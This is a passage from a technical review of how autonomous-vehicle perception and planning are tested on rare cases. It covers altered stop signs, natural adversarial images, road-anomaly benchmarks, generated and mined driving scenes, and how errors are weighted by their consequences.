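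Rahmani and colleagues also separate data-driven edge cases, which engineers find by analysing large datasets, from knowledge-driven ones, which experts derive from their knowledge of the world. The moon is a data-driven case, since hardly anyone would have predicted it. The first prototype of the loop used the knowledge-driven approach.

### The stop-sign prototype

In 2022, Amos-Binks and Gilpin defined an assessment with five parts, written (T, D, KG, S, A). T is a set of tasks, each pairing an object with an observable action, such as a stop sign with stopping at the line. D is a set of decision makers to compare the agent with, such as a defensive driver and an aggressive one. KG is a knowledge graph, a network of facts that each relate two things. S is a set of synthesis functions, each of which changes one property of an object. A is an alignment function, which calculates which decision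 maker the agent most resembles.

For each object in turn, the procedure looks up its properties in the knowledge graph, applies the matching synthesis function to real pictures, and records how the agent responds to the altered pictures. At the end, the alignment function compares these responses with those of the decision makers.

The prototype used ConceptNet, a public collection of common-sense facts, as its knowledge graph. A query for "stop sign" returned the facts that stop signs are red and white, stand at street corners and control traffic. Colour was a leading property, so the researchers altered it. This method depends on the facts being accurate. Amos-Binks and Gilpin give the shape of a stop sign as a hexagon, although stop signs have eight sides, and a synthesis function that relied on this entry would produce six-sided stop signs, which do not exist.

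The agent was ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier. From a public set of road-sign pictures, the researchers took the 91 that showed stop signs and picked ten by hand, looking for a prominent sign, few colours and a plain background because their method can fail on busy pictures. They laid a colour mask over each picture and adjusted it until the classifier's output changed, for up to 30 iterations. They did this separately for the red, green and blue channels, whose values together make up each pixel's colour.

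Changing the red channel altered the labels of all ten pictures within three to six iterations. Changing green altered nine labels, and changing blue altered seven. Seven pictures changed label whichever channel was changed. The new labels included "spotlight", "digital clock", "analog clock" and "bolo tie". Amos-Binks and Gilpin conclude that ResNet-50 is not very robust to small colour changes.

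One of the seven is doubtful. It shows a stop sign together with a traffic light, and in the green channel its label changed only from "traffic light" to the synonym "stoplight". ResNet-50 also has no label for stop signs, so the researchers accepted "street sign" instead. A stop sign that the classifier mistook for a speed-limit sign would therefore have counted as correct, even though this is the confusion that matters most to a driver.

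The larger difficulty is that the researchers found the masks by gradient descent, which repeatedly works out which small change will move the model's output in the desired direction and then makes it. Attackers search for adversarial inputs in much the same way. Amos-Binks and Gilpin distinguish their work from such attacks because they change meaningful properties like colour, whereas attackers add noise that people cannot see. But real fading depends on paint and sunlight, not on a classifier's weak points. The result shows that harmful colour changes exist, but not how often weather produces them, and there is no way to convert three iterations into years of sun exposure.

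The prototype doesn't measure harm. The defensive driver stops at 95 per cent of signs, give or take 3, and the aggressive driver at 50 per cent, give or take 5. The researchers say they chose these figures for illustration only. A statistical test matched ResNet-50 to the aggressive driver, but this finding depends on the invented figures, and the classifier never controlled a vehicle. A stronger study would use photographs of a random sample of signs of different ages, a detector that can recognise stop signs, and human participants who see the same pictures. Amos-Binks and Gilpin planned to add more models and to study human drivers.

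### Photographs that already fool a model

Instead of altering pictures, researchers can search for real ones that models get wrong. In *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) built the best-known collection, ImageNet-A, from 7,500 unmodified photographs in 200 ImageNet classes. They left out fine distinctions, such as Norwich versus Norfolk terriers, so that every mistake would be a gross error, such as classifying a Persian cat as a candle.

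Hendrycks and colleagues downloaded 81,413 dragonfly photographs to get 80 for ImageNet-A. They ran two versions of ResNet-50 on ten crops of each photograph, and discarded it if either version labelled any crop correctly or gave the right class more than 15 per cent confidence. That left 8,925. They then limited how often any one wrong label could appear, which left 1,452, and chose the final 80 by hand. The graduate students who did the checking memorised the class list so that they could reject pictures that fitted two classes. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that people label about 90 per cent of ImageNet-A correctly.

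DenseNet-121, which was not used in the filtering, got about 2 per cent right, while ordinary classifiers got at least 90 per cent on normal pictures of the same classes. The 2 per cent figure is now out of date, but the kinds of mistake are still instructive. Networks relied on colour and texture, and also on background, which led them to label pictures of feeders as hummingbirds. Across pictures of a swimming alligator, the label changed between cliff, lynx and fox squirrel. The Tempe crash showed that such changes can be dangerous in a car if downstream software discards an object's history whenever its label changes.

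Selecting pictures that one model fails on biases the set against that model, which can then score far below an equally accurate one. Suppose models A and B each label 900 of 1,000 photographs correctly, and a tester keeps only the 100 that A gets wrong. A scores zero on this set. If B's mistakes are unrelated to A's, B gets about 90 of the 100 right, and if half of B's mistakes coincide with A's, it gets 50.

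*Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) measured this effect on language tasks. A tested model's rank never improved when the filter came from the same pretrained network. With the strongest filters, all models scored between 35 and 45 per cent on two of the tasks, so a few examples could change the ranking. The result for DenseNet-121 suggests that image classifiers of that period shared many of their mistakes, which reduces the bias but does not remove it.

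A perception challenge that draws on one company's failures has the same problem. The cases help that company's engineers find faults, but a regulator who used them to rank several companies would put that company at a disadvantage. The organisers could pool failures from many fleets, or select cases without consulting any model. *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models* (2021) describes ObjectNet, a collection of the second kind. Its makers crowd-sourced the pictures and controlled the objects' backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints.

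### Unknown objects on the road

Every object in ImageNet-A belongs to a class that the model knows. Road-anomaly benchmarks test for objects outside the list. They build on semantic segmentation, in which software assigns each pixel of a picture to a class such as road, car or building. In anomaly segmentation, the software also gives each pixel a score for how badly the known classes explain it. A simple version is

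anomaly score = 1 − highest class probability.

If the software gives a pixel a 50 per cent chance of being road and smaller chances of everything else, the score is 0.5. If it gives a grey box a 99 per cent chance of being road, the score is only 0.01 and the box goes unnoticed. Better methods are designed to prevent this overconfidence.

*Fishyscapes* (2019) was the first public benchmark of this kind for urban driving. Its Static part consists of street scenes with foreign objects pasted in, and its Lost & Found part contains photographs of real hazards on the road. *SegmentMeIfYouCan* (2021) followed with two tracks, one for objects of any unknown class and one for anything lying on the road, known or unknown. Both benchmarks are small. *OoDIS* (2024), which extends them to telling individual objects apart, lists 275 test images for Lost & Found, 100 for the unknown-object track and 412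 for the obstacle track.

Researchers report two main metrics. The first, average precision (AP), is calculated as it is for object detectors, but over pixels instead of boxes and with only one class, "anomalous". The second, the false-positive rate at 95 per cent recall (FPR95), is the share of normal pixels the software flags when its threshold is set so that it flags 95 per cent of the anomalous pixels.

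The two measures can give very different impressions. Suppose a picture has a million pixels of road, and 1,200 of them show a fallen box. At an FPR95 of 2 per cent, the software flags 1,140 pixels of the box and about 20,000 pixels of ordinary road. Only about one flagged pixel in 19 is correct, even though 2 per cent sounds excellent. Both measures also give more weight to large objects, because a sofa covers more pixels than a brick, so software can reach 95 per cent recall across a test set while missing several small objects entirely. SegmentMeIfYouCan therefore adds measures that treat each connected object as a unit.

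Scores have risen steeply. Most of the figures below come from *LARAD*, in which Mu, Chen and Xu (2026) compare their own method with earlier ones. The Fishyscapes results for *OoDDINO* (2025) come from its developers. SML dates from 2021, PEBAL from 2022, and UNO and MultiShiftSeg from 2024.

| Test set | Early method: AP / FPR95 (%) | Highest AP by July 2026 (%) | Lowest FPR95 by July 2026 (%) |
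|---|---|---|---|
| SegmentMeIfYouCan, unknown objects | 49.1 / 40.8 (PEBAL) | 96.6 (LARAD) | 2.0 (UNO) |
| SegmentMeIfYouCan, obstacles | 5.0 / 12.7 (PEBAL) | 95.3 (MultiShiftSeg) | 0.05 (OoDDINO) |
| RoadAnomaly | 45.1 / 44.6 (PEBAL) | 96.4 (PixOOD) | 4.0 (LARAD) |
| Fishyscapes Lost & Found | 36.6 / 14.5 (SML) | 93.6 (PixOOD) | 0.06 (OoDDINO) |
| Fishyscapes Static | 48.7 / 16.8 (SML) | 98.0 (LARAD) | 0.04 (LARAD) |

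No method performs best on every dataset. LARAD uses the layout of the scene to decide whether an object is out of place, and it does poorly on the small, isolated objects in Lost & Found, with an AP of 77.8. PixOOD compares each image patch with 1,000 stored prototypes per known class and flags the patch if it fits no known class, so it needs no examples of anomalies in training.

### High scores on a narrow task

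These figures cover only the road surface and the pavement, because the scoring program ignores sky, buildings and vegetation. *Towards Real-Time PixOOD* (de Martino, Aromolo and colleagues, 2026) removed this restriction on the original Lost and Found dataset, where the labels cover the whole picture. The AP of a compact PixOOD fell from 87.46 to 0.20 per cent. Its FPR95, the share of non-hazard pixels wrongly flagged when 95 per cent of hazard pixels are caught, rose from 1.81 to 70.49 per cent.

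A car could reasonably ignore the sky, so the full-frame score makes PixOOD look worse than it would be in a well-designed system. But the benchmark supplies a perfect outline of the road, which a car would have to estimate. If that estimate leaves out a pallet on the road, the anomaly detector never examines it. PixOOD's performance in a working car therefore lies somewhere between the two scores, but these tests can't determine where.

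A method can lead the usual rankings and still be too slow for driving, because the rankings don't include speed. On the type of computer used in vehicles, the compact PixOOD originally processed about four images a second. A car travelling at 72 kilometres an hour covers nearly five metres between images at that rate. De Martino and colleagues raised the rate to 75 a second, at reduced resolution. LARAD processes about 14 a second on a powerful desktop graphics card.

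Mu and colleagues argue that many methods detect unusual texture when they should detect danger. A traffic cone looks the same at the roadside and in the middle of a lane, but it is a hazard only in the lane. To teach the difference, they cut familiar objects out of ordinary street pictures and pasted them onto the road, producing more than 6,000 training images. Adding these images raised LARAD's AP on RoadAnomaly from 92.1 to 94.1 per cent. LARAD still flagged a carriage and some distant mountains, because neither had appeared in its training scenes.

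*AD4AD* (2026) points out that both SegmentMeIfYouCan test sets contain only pictures with anomalies, so scores on them are a limited measure of false alarms. A car may drive for hours without meeting an anomaly, and a detector that raised one false alarm a minute during that time would be unusable whatever its score on these pictures. *AD4AD* also criticises Lost and Found for its lack of variety in roads and Fishyscapes for its artificial anomalies.

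Newer test sets address some of these gaps. *Open-World Panoptic Segmentation* (2024) introduced PANIC, a set of 800 images with 58 unknown categories, including forklifts and recumbent bicycles. The test answers are not public. *DriveOSS* (2026) covers 52 real driving scenes by day and night, in rain and snow, and tests whether systems can find anomalies in three dimensions instead of in a flat image. Its experiments show that unseen objects remain a major challenge for current 3D systems, so the scores above 90 per cent on the older camera benchmarks do not mean the problem is solved.

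### Checking generated pictures

Real anomalies are rare, so researchers have long added artificial ones. The oldest method is to cut an object from one picture and paste it into another. The object often doesn't match the new picture in brightness, scale or colour, so a detector may learn to spot the pasting instead of the object. Image generators blend objects in better, but they may put a sofa in the air or make a dog as tall as a lorry.

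Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) try to control both problems in *ClimaOoD*. Their generator starts from a map that marks which parts of a scene are road, building and so on. A diffusion model, an image generator that works by gradually removing noise, paints a street scene over this map in the chosen weather. A second component proposes places for an object within the drivable area and scales them by distance. The diffusion model then fills the chosen place with a named object, such as a dog or a sofa, taking the surrounding scene into account. Finally, another model finds the new object from its name and draws its outline, which becomes the correct answer for the test.

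Liu and colleagues produced 10,230 pictures this way, with 93 kinds of object in six types of scene and six weather conditions. They screened the pictures by hand and selected 1,200 for testing, favouring clear labels, a balance of scenes and weather, and realistic situations. Across four existing methods, the average FPR95 was 7.8 per cent in clear weather and 11.0 per cent in bad weather. This difference would have been hard to detect with the older benchmarks, which consist mostly of clear-weather pictures.

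The screening removes obvious errors but may also make the test easier. A person looking for clear labels is likely to reject a half-hidden object in fog because its outline is unclear, but such objects are among those a car most needs to handle. If the model that automatically draws the outlines misses part of an object, the test will penalise a detector that finds that part. Liu and colleagues also took the test pictures from the set they offer for training, so anyone who trains on that set must first remove the test pictures.

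Two further checks would make generated tests more convincing. People who don't know the intended answer could label the pictures, which would give a human score like the 90 per cent for ImageNet-A. The tester could also use the same generator to insert ordinary cars and pedestrians. If a detector flags these as anomalies too, it is responding to traces of the generator, and its score on sofas and dogs is weak evidence that it can detect unusual objects.

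Liu and colleagues retrained the four methods with their generated pictures and tested them on older benchmarks. For one method, RbA, the FPR95 on Fishyscapes Lost & Found fell from 3.97 to 3.52 per cent. The generated pictures thus resemble photographs of real hazards enough to be useful for training. The experiment does not show whether a detector's errors on generated objects predict its errors on real ones.

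### Vision-language models and the meaning of "unknown"

Vision-language models learn from huge numbers of pictures paired with text, so they contain some information about objects that no driving dataset lists. *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (2026) added such information to an existing detector, Mask2Anomaly, and raised its AP on the Lost & Found part of Fishyscapes from 46.0 to 69.5 per cent. *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (2026) used CLIP, a model that matches pictures with descriptions, and needed no retraining. With added text prompts for unknown objects, it reached 75.0 per cent on the same Lost & Found data.

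Both results are large gains over their starting points, but PixOOD, which uses no text, scored 93.6 per cent. Mu and colleagues argue that vision-language models have no explicit way to represent where things belong, so they struggle to judge whether an object is out of place. Prompts also restore part of the closed-world assumption, because someone has to choose the words in advance. These benchmarks contain foreign objects, not faded or discoloured versions of familiar ones, so the gains don't show how such models would handle the stop signs of the 2022 prototype.

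Large pretrained models also change what a test of unknown objects measures. PixOOD takes its image features from DINOv2, a model pretrained on a very large collection of pictures, which probably included many dogs and sofas. Such objects are "unknown" only because they are missing from the list of driving classes. Hendrycks and colleagues faced this problem with ImageNet-O, a companion to ImageNet-A with 2,000 pictures from classes outside the standard ImageNet list. They advised researchers to train only on the standard classes, because the test would be trivial for a model trained on the larger ImageNet collection. Car developers have no reason to follow this advice, since wider training makes their product safer. Organisers of a perception challenge must therefore keep finding objects that were absent from the training data, and they can verify the absence only if developers disclose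 what that data contained.

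## Generating and collecting rare scenes

Even software that recognises every faded sign and foreign object can misread a scene made up of familiar objects. In the standard example, from June 2021, a Tesla was following a truck that carried switched-off traffic lights as cargo, and the car's display showed traffic lights appearing one after another down the highway. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 533* classes this as a misidentification, but Amos-Binks and colleagues consider the labels correct and attribute the error to how the software interpreted the scene.

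Futurism's *Who put all these traffic lights in the middle of the road?* puts the car's speed at over 80 miles (129 kilometres) an hour. The database entry doesn't mention braking, but it is realistic to fear that such a car might stop on a freeway. According to Tesla's *Traffic Light and Stop Sign Control*, a page from a more recent owner's manual, the feature slows the car for every traffic light it detects, including green ones.

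### What the car would have to know

The simplest clue is motion. If the car travels at speed v and its distance d to a light changes at the rate Δd/Δt, the light itself moves along the road at

u = v + Δd/Δt.

At 129 kilometres an hour, the car covers about 36 metres a second. A signal at a junction ahead gets 36 metres closer every second, so u is zero. The lights on the truck stay at the same distance, so u is 36 metres a second, and no working traffic signal travels at that speed. The software may assume that all traffic lights are fixed to the road. That would explain the trail on the display, because the software would leave each detection behind and then find another light further on. This is only an inference from how the display looked.

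When a truck carrying traffic lights stops in a queue, the car can no longer use motion to tell them from real signals. It must instead recognize that the lights lie within the truck's outline, point in odd directions, and appear where the map shows no junction. Each of these clues can also mislead. Maps may omit temporary signals at roadworks, and an unlit signal at a real junction may have lost power.

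A blanket rule to ignore signs on vehicles would be worse than the original fault, because it would also apply to the stop arm of a school bus. Amos-Binks and Gilpin point out that people also carry stop signs at roadworks and where children cross. They conclude that testing and monitoring for such scenes requires another layer of reasoning. That layer has to determine what a sign is attached to and who it is meant for.

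### From one truck to a family of scenes

The truck is misleading because its cargo is an object that normally stands still and controls traffic. The rare-scenes loop varies this feature to create a family of tests. Amos-Binks and colleagues suggest fallen signs and advertisements painted on large trucks. A stop sign in a mural would also fit.

Just as the tests with the moon need real yellow lights, each of these scenes needs a companion in which the sign does apply. The pairs might look like this:

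| Generated scene in which the sign or signal does not apply | Companion scene in which it does |
|---|---|
| Traffic lights as cargo on a flatbed truck | Portable traffic light at roadworks |
| Stop sign in an advertisement on the side of a truck | Stop arm extended from a school bus |
| Stop sign painted in a mural | Real stop sign in front of the same mural |
| Discarded stop sign lying beside a freeway | Stop sign that has just fallen over at its junction |

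The last companion is legally debatable, but stopping at such a junction does little harm. In the mural pair, the painted sign and the real one can look identical in a single photograph. As the car approaches, the real sign shifts against the wall behind it and the painted one doesn't, and lidar measures the painted sign as part of a flat surface and the real one as a separate object. A generator that produces only single pictures would leave out the information needed to tell them apart.

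*Contextual Reasoning for Scene Generation (Technical Report)* (2023) describes one systematic way to produce such variants. A program starts from an existing scene and searches for a changed version that is realistic, dangerous in a way an engineer has specified, and otherwise as close as possible to the original. It judges realism against an ontology, a formal description of what kinds of things exist and how they relate. If a car stops in the wrong place whenever a junction has both a stop sign and a painted stop line, the engineer specifies that combination and the program adds the missing element to other scenes. The program outputs a description of the scene, which a renderer must still turn into sensor data. Because the engineer has to diagnose the problem first, the method is better at producing more examples of known dangers than at finding new ones.

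### What generators usually search for

Most scene generators pursue a different aim. Ding, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Safety-Critical Scenario Generation for Autonomous Driving*, define a driving scenario as a combination of three sets:

x = {S, I, B}.

S is the static environment, such as the road and its signs. I holds the starting positions and properties of everything that can move, and B holds what those things then do. The generator looks for settings θ that make the expected value of a risk measure f(x) as large as possible. A common measure is the time to collision between a car and the vehicle in front:

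time to collision = gap / (speed of the car behind − speed of the car in front).

Time to collision is the gap between two vehicles divided by the speed at which it is closing, so a car 20 metres behind a truck and closing at 10 metres a second has two seconds left. The formula applies only if the car behind is faster. If a Tesla follows a truck carrying traffic lights and matches its speed, the gap never closes, so a generator that searches for short times to collision would miss the scene. It could find the scene only if its risk measure included how the car interprets the lights.

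### Editing existing scenes

DANGER is a program that makes scenes in driving datasets more dangerous by moving the vehicles in them. In *A Framework for Generating Dangerous Scenes for Testing Robustness*, Xu, Mi and Gilpin (2022) object that the usual datasets are realistic but "designed to be faultless", with no difficult manoeuvres or other unusual events.

The program writes each change to a file, such as a new position for one car, and passes the file to a renderer that redraws the picture. Xu, Mi and Gilpin built on 3D-SDN, earlier software that handles the meaning, geometry and texture of a scene separately. This separation is useful because moving a car in a picture changes more than its position. A car that moves from 40 metres away to 20 must appear twice as wide, hide whatever is now behind it, and uncover the road where it used to be.

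Xu, Mi and Gilpin refer to five dangerous "primitives", or basic patterns. Their five published demonstrations show a car leaving a parking lot, a cut-in from the opposite direction, a lane change and two ordinary cut-ins. They first applied the patterns to scenes from virtual KITTI and virtual KITTI 2, which are computer-generated counterparts of real recordings.

A year later, in the master's thesis *A Framework for Generating Dangerous Scenes*, Xu extended DANGER to recordings from Waymo and compared networks on original and altered data. Xu used Grad-CAM, which highlights the parts of a picture that most influenced a network's output, and measured how unstable the highlights were. Unstable highlights may indicate that a network relies on the wrong parts of a picture, but they don't measure whether the car would have hit something.

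### Adversarial traffic

DANGER applies patterns that people chose in advance. Challenger and SCENGE, both published in 2026, search for trouble automatically.

*Challenger* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) starts from nuScenes, a public dataset of 20-second urban driving scenes. It takes the road map and the box around each object, picks one background vehicle at random, and gives it a new path that makes driving harder for the car under test. All other road users keep their recorded movements. A diffusion model trained on real driving proposes a batch of paths, and a simulator with a simple model of steering and acceleration computes how the vehicle would actually follow each one. A scoring program then rewards paths that pass close to the test car and penalises collisions and driving off the road. Challenger keeps mostly the best paths, varies them slightly and repeats the process. Finally,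 another generative model turns the chosen scene into video from six cameras.

To make the scenes fair, Challenger keeps only those in which the new path is free of collisions and the test car can get through safely by following the route it took in the original recording.

Xu, Li and colleagues tested four driving systems that use camera images to plan the next three seconds of driving. They counted a collision when the planned path would hit an object. Because the renderer itself might cause errors, they also tested the systems on the original scenes redrawn by the same renderer. The average collision rates were as follows.

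| System | Original scenes (%) | Same scenes, redrawn (%) | Challenger scenes (%) | Challenger rate divided by redrawn rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 0.29 | 0.32 | 3.95 | 12 |
| VAD | 0.26 | 0.37 | 7.05 | 19 |
| SparseDrive | 0.11 | 0.16 | 1.03 | 7 |
| DiffusionDrive | 0.10 | 0.16 | 1.67 | 10 |

The published increases, from 8.6 to 26.1 times, use the original photographs as the baseline. The redrawn scenes are the fairer baseline, and the deterioration against them is smaller but still large. The search also raised the failure rate. In a trial on 20 scenes, UniAD failed on 6.17 per cent of samples from the full method, and on 0.13 per cent when Xu, Li and colleagues removed the scoring step.

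In one failure, UniAD predicted that a vehicle would turn right, but the vehicle overtook on the right. In another, it predicted that a vehicle would go straight, but the vehicle cut in from the left. UniAD evidently detected both vehicles but wrongly predicted what they would do next.

*Adversarial Generation and Collaborative Evolution of Safety-Critical Scenarios for Autonomous Vehicles* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes SCENGE, a system that takes a one-sentence description of harmless traffic, such as a car driving across a corner, and uses a language model to add one dangerous road user. To keep the danger plausible, the language model uses 27 traffic rules from the United States, Germany and China, 100 questions from driving-licence tests, and 14 typical pre-crash situations from a report by the US vehicle safety regulator. SCENGE then fills in a template of program code and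 runs the scene in CARLA, a driving simulator.

In a second stage, SCENGE adds ten background vehicles and alters the paths of the four that most affect the encounter. It moves them closer to the test car, leaving it less room to escape, and into its line of sight to the dangerous road user. Another term in the calculation discourages jerky movement. Altering six vehicles instead of four lowered the collision rate, perhaps because the test car reacted to the disruption by driving cautiously.

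Across 800 scenes, three driving agents trained by trial and error collided in 82.0 per cent of runs on average. The headline improvement of 31.96 per cent means that this rate is 31.96 percentage points above the mean for five earlier generators. The best of the five, ChatScene, reached 75.1 per cent, which is 6.9 points lower. These figures compare generators and don't measure how much worse the agents drove than in normal traffic.

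Only one experiment with SCENGE includes that comparison. LMDrive, a driving system built on a large vision-language model, scored 87.7 in harmless traffic, 83.7 with one dangerous road user, and 80.4 when the background traffic was also altered. The last two scores each have a reported spread of about five points either way, so the decline is modest and uncertain.

Thirty licensed drivers watched 40 of the generated scenes and rated their plausibility at 4.77 out of 5. The rating is good evidence that the traffic is not absurd, but it is no evidence that the simulated images resemble what a real camera would record, because the drivers judged the situations and not the sensor data. Liu, Guo and colleagues also staged two of the situations with a real vehicle on a closed road, 15 times each, though the results may not apply to ordinary roads.

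### Mining real driving

Researchers can search recordings for rare scenes instead of inventing them. In *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving*, Wagner, Taş and colleagues (2026) recorded for two years in and around Karlsruhe, Heidelberg, Mannheim and the Black Forest. Their dataset, KITScenes LongTail, contains 1,000 nine-second scenes, or two and a half hours in total. The test set consists of 400 of these scenes.

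One team planned routes through many construction zones and selected scenes with road closures, accidents or bad weather. They also treated as rare anything outside the most common 80 per cent of nuScenes. This includes overtaking at more than 100 kilometres an hour, and night driving, because about 88 per cent of nuScenes is daytime. The rule is clear and repeatable, but it identifies what is uncommon in one dataset, and night driving is common on real roads.

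A driving system receives the pictures, the car's recent path and an instruction such as "overtake truck driving on the right", and plans the next five seconds. The scoring program compares its plan with several reference paths, each of which has a value:

- 10 for driving like the expert,
- 7 for the right manoeuvre at the wrong speed,
- 4 for a reasonable manoeuvre that ignores the instruction,
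- 1 for leaving the road without a crash,
- 0 for a crash.

For the first three kinds, the program multiplies the value by the plan's similarity to the closest reference and deducts up to two points for a jerky or winding path. A plan with a similarity of 0.75 to the wrong-speed path gets 0.75 × 7 = 5.25. A plan that resembles none of the references gets 3.5 before deductions. This is fairer than measuring the distance from one expert's path, because several good manoeuvres may be possible in a strange situation.

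The best system, Alpamayo 2, averaged 5.06, while UniAD averaged 3.29. Alpamayo 2's median was only 3.5, the score for a plan without a close match, so the scenes it handled well raised its average considerably.

Ten of the systems wrote out their reasoning before planning a path. In 50 to 97 per cent of scenes, depending on the system, the path left out at least one action stated in that reasoning. In one case, the written reasoning described a closed lane and an intention to slow down and steer slightly left, but the planned path went straight on at the same speed. Carrying out the stated actions with a simple model of vehicle motion raised the average score for eight of the ten systems. Wagner and colleagues think decisions in rare situations have replaced perception as the main obstacle for self-driving cars. Their results support this view for cases like the closed lane but don't settle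 the question, because the test doesn't score perception separately.

Waymo's Open E2E benchmark is for systems that plan a path directly from camera images. Wagner and colleagues report that it covers 12 American cities, includes construction zones, debris and special vehicles, and requires a five-second plan. It scores plans using feedback from human raters. When they wrote, it supplied camera images only for the current moment, so a system using those images alone could not see that the lights on a truck were keeping pace with the car.

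The largest of the three collections comes from Motional, a developer of self-driving cars. *Cracking the Long-Tail Code in Autonomous Driving with nuReasoning* (Kannan, 2026) describes 20,000 clips, totalling 105 hours, that Motional selected from 10,000 hours of human driving. Models and people verified the clips together. The clips show unexpected pedestrians, wrong-way drivers, lane closures, animals and debris, as well as conditions that make it hard to see, such as reflections, cluttered signage and poor light. The 247,000 annotations explain where things are, why a certain action is right and what would have happened otherwise.

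Motional calls nuReasoning the first and largest open dataset of its kind and says that it enables better planning scores. Kannan, a Motional vice-president, gives no scoring rule or results for any system. Motional released the first part in June 2026 and planned to release the rest in August, with a public contest from September to December. If a model helps select the unusual clips, it may miss scenes that it misclassifies as ordinary, which are the most important ones to include in a perception challenge.

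### Closing the loop with realistic pictures

KITScenes LongTail and Challenger are open-loop tests, so they don't show what happens after an error. To find out, a tester must generate images from viewpoints that no camera has recorded.

Conventional simulators can let traffic react to the driving system being tested, as Bench2Drive does in CARLA, but Wagner and colleagues note that CARLA's sensor data differ greatly from real data. The main alternative is neural rendering, in which a network learns to draw new views of real scenes. These views look much more like camera pictures, but the method takes heavy computation and tends to produce visual artefacts.

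NeuroNCAP tests driving systems that plan from camera images, using realistic images in a closed loop. The software generates what the cameras would see, the driving system plans a path, the simulated car moves along it, and the software generates the next images from the car's new position. The tester can therefore judge the whole encounter, including any recovery from an early mistake. According to Xu, Li and colleagues, NeuroNCAP's scenarios are built by hand and fall into a few fixed categories, which limits their variety.

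On scenes from Bench2Drive, Wagner and colleagues found a correlation of 0.59 between their open-loop score and the closed-loop driving score. The open-loop score therefore accounts for roughly a third of the variation in closed-loop results (0.59² ≈ 0.35). This makes it useful for comparing many systems with little computation, but not for predicting how a particular car will perform in a particular encounter.

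Driving world models could supply both variety and feedback. These networks predict how a scene will develop, often as video, and some can account for the car's own actions. In principle, a tester could let a driving system steer through a world that the network generates as the system drives. Xu, Li and colleagues mention this as a future direction for Challenger and observe that most existing video generators reproduce everyday traffic.

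Claims about realism are more common than measurements of it, but Challenger provides both. Xu, Li and colleagues describe the quality of their generated video as generally comparable to that of nuScenes. However, their imaging quality score fell from 0.380 for the original recordings to 0.347 for the same scenes redrawn. All four driving systems also had collision rates 10 to 65 per cent higher on the redrawn scenes, although the traffic had not changed. The absolute increases were small. For DiffusionDrive, the rise was about four extra collisions in 6,000 samples, which could be chance. Still, testers who use generated video should always run this control, in which the original scenes are redrawn with the same traffic.

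Computing time is a further limit. Challenger needs almost 14 minutes on four graphics processors to generate one scene, and about half of that time is spent rendering the images. The image generator also works only from a road map and boxes around vehicles, pedestrians and obstacles, which would not specify that a truck is loaded with traffic lights.

World models can also plan paths. Epona, one such model, averaged 2.74 on KITScenes LongTail, lower than UniAD. The score measures its driving, so it is little evidence of how faithful its images would be if used to test other systems.

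### Real scenes or generated ones

The main advantage of real scenes is that nobody can dismiss them as impossible. If a car fails at a generated road closure, the developer can blame the generator, sometimes correctly, but has to explain a failure at a recorded one.

Suitable real scenes are scarce. Motional kept about one hour in a hundred of the driving it searched, and Wagner and colleagues got 400 test scenes from two years of recording. A type of scene that makes up 1 per cent of those 400 has only four examples, so its measured failure rate can only be 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent. Public scenes also stop being novel once systems have trained on them, and Motional publishes nuReasoning largely for training. Amos-Binks and colleagues add that a system may pass fixed benchmark tasks using rules that don't generalise.

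Generators remove the shortage of rare scenes by producing hundreds of versions of one situation, which can show exactly where a system begins to fail. But their images can be unrealistic, and somebody has to decide what they may vary. DANGER uses five patterns. SCENGE draws on 14 kinds of crash from a 2007 report. Its language model can combine these in new ways, but it is still instructed to include a road user who breaks the rules, which the truck driver in 2021 did not do.

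There is a stronger case for starting with real oddities and using generators to vary them, as the rare-scenes loop does. A few dozen variants of a truck video can show whether a car relies on the motion of the lights, on the map or on the lights being off, which a single video can't. Real driving is still needed to find new oddities and to estimate how often each kind occurs, since generating 500 variants of a truck doesn't show how many such trucks are on the road.

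### Unusual drivers in plain view

Many tests of rare scenes actually test rare behaviour. *Generative AI for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025), a survey, lists many generators that steer other vehicles into dangerous paths. AdvDiffuser, for example, guides their movements with a model that rewards collisions, and RouteGAN produces scenarios specifically for testing planners. In terms of Ding and colleagues' three sets, these generators vary B and leave the static environment unchanged. The dangerous car is often an ordinary one in full view, and the difficulty is predicting what it will do.

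Some tests leave out perception. *AdvSim* (Wang, Pun and colleagues, 2021) criticises the traditional practice of giving the planner the true positions of all road users. A planner tested this way can't miss a pedestrian behind a parked van, because the simulator gives it the pedestrian's position.

SCENGE goes further than most methods by deliberately hiding the danger. When Liu, Guo and colleagues removed the term that makes background traffic block the line of sight, the average collision rate fell only from 82.0 to 79.4 per cent. Removing the term that brings other vehicles closer lowered it to 78.6 per cent. The first drop probably understates the effect of hiding road users, since many of the basic scenes already include a hidden one, such as a pedestrian who steps out from behind a truck.

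A perception challenge could reuse these scenes by keeping the traffic the same and making it harder to see. The same cut-in could happen in low sun, in spray from a truck or with one headlight broken, and the tester could compare the results with those in clear daylight. The scenes in which signs become cargo or decoration need good light and orderly traffic instead, so that the only difficulty is understanding why the sign is there.

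## Weighing errors by their consequences

A tester needs consequence weights to score a system's mistakes on altered objects and rare scenes. Some researchers set these weights by judgement, and others derive them from how the car's own planner reacts.

### Expected loss

The basic tool comes from decision theory. If error i has probability p_i and consequence weight w_i, then

expected loss = p₁w₁ + p₂w₂ + … + p_n w_n.

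The National Academies apply the same kind of sum to whole driving scenarios, but here it applies to single errors. On a fixed set of test objects, the tester can replace the probability of each kind of error with the number of errors of that kind.

Take 10,000 objects, of which 100 are in the car's path and 9,900 are not, and let a miss in the path cost 1,000 and any other miss cost 1. (These numbers are invented.)

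| | Misses in the path | Misses elsewhere | Recall | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 5 | 95 | 99% | 5,095 |
| Detector B | 1 | 299 | 97% | 1,299 |

Detector A has better recall than B, but its loss is almost four times as high when a miss in the path has a weight of 1,000. If that weight is w, A's loss is 5w + 95 and B's is w + 299, so B is better whenever w is above 51. People who disagree about whether the weight should be 100 or 1,000 would still choose B.

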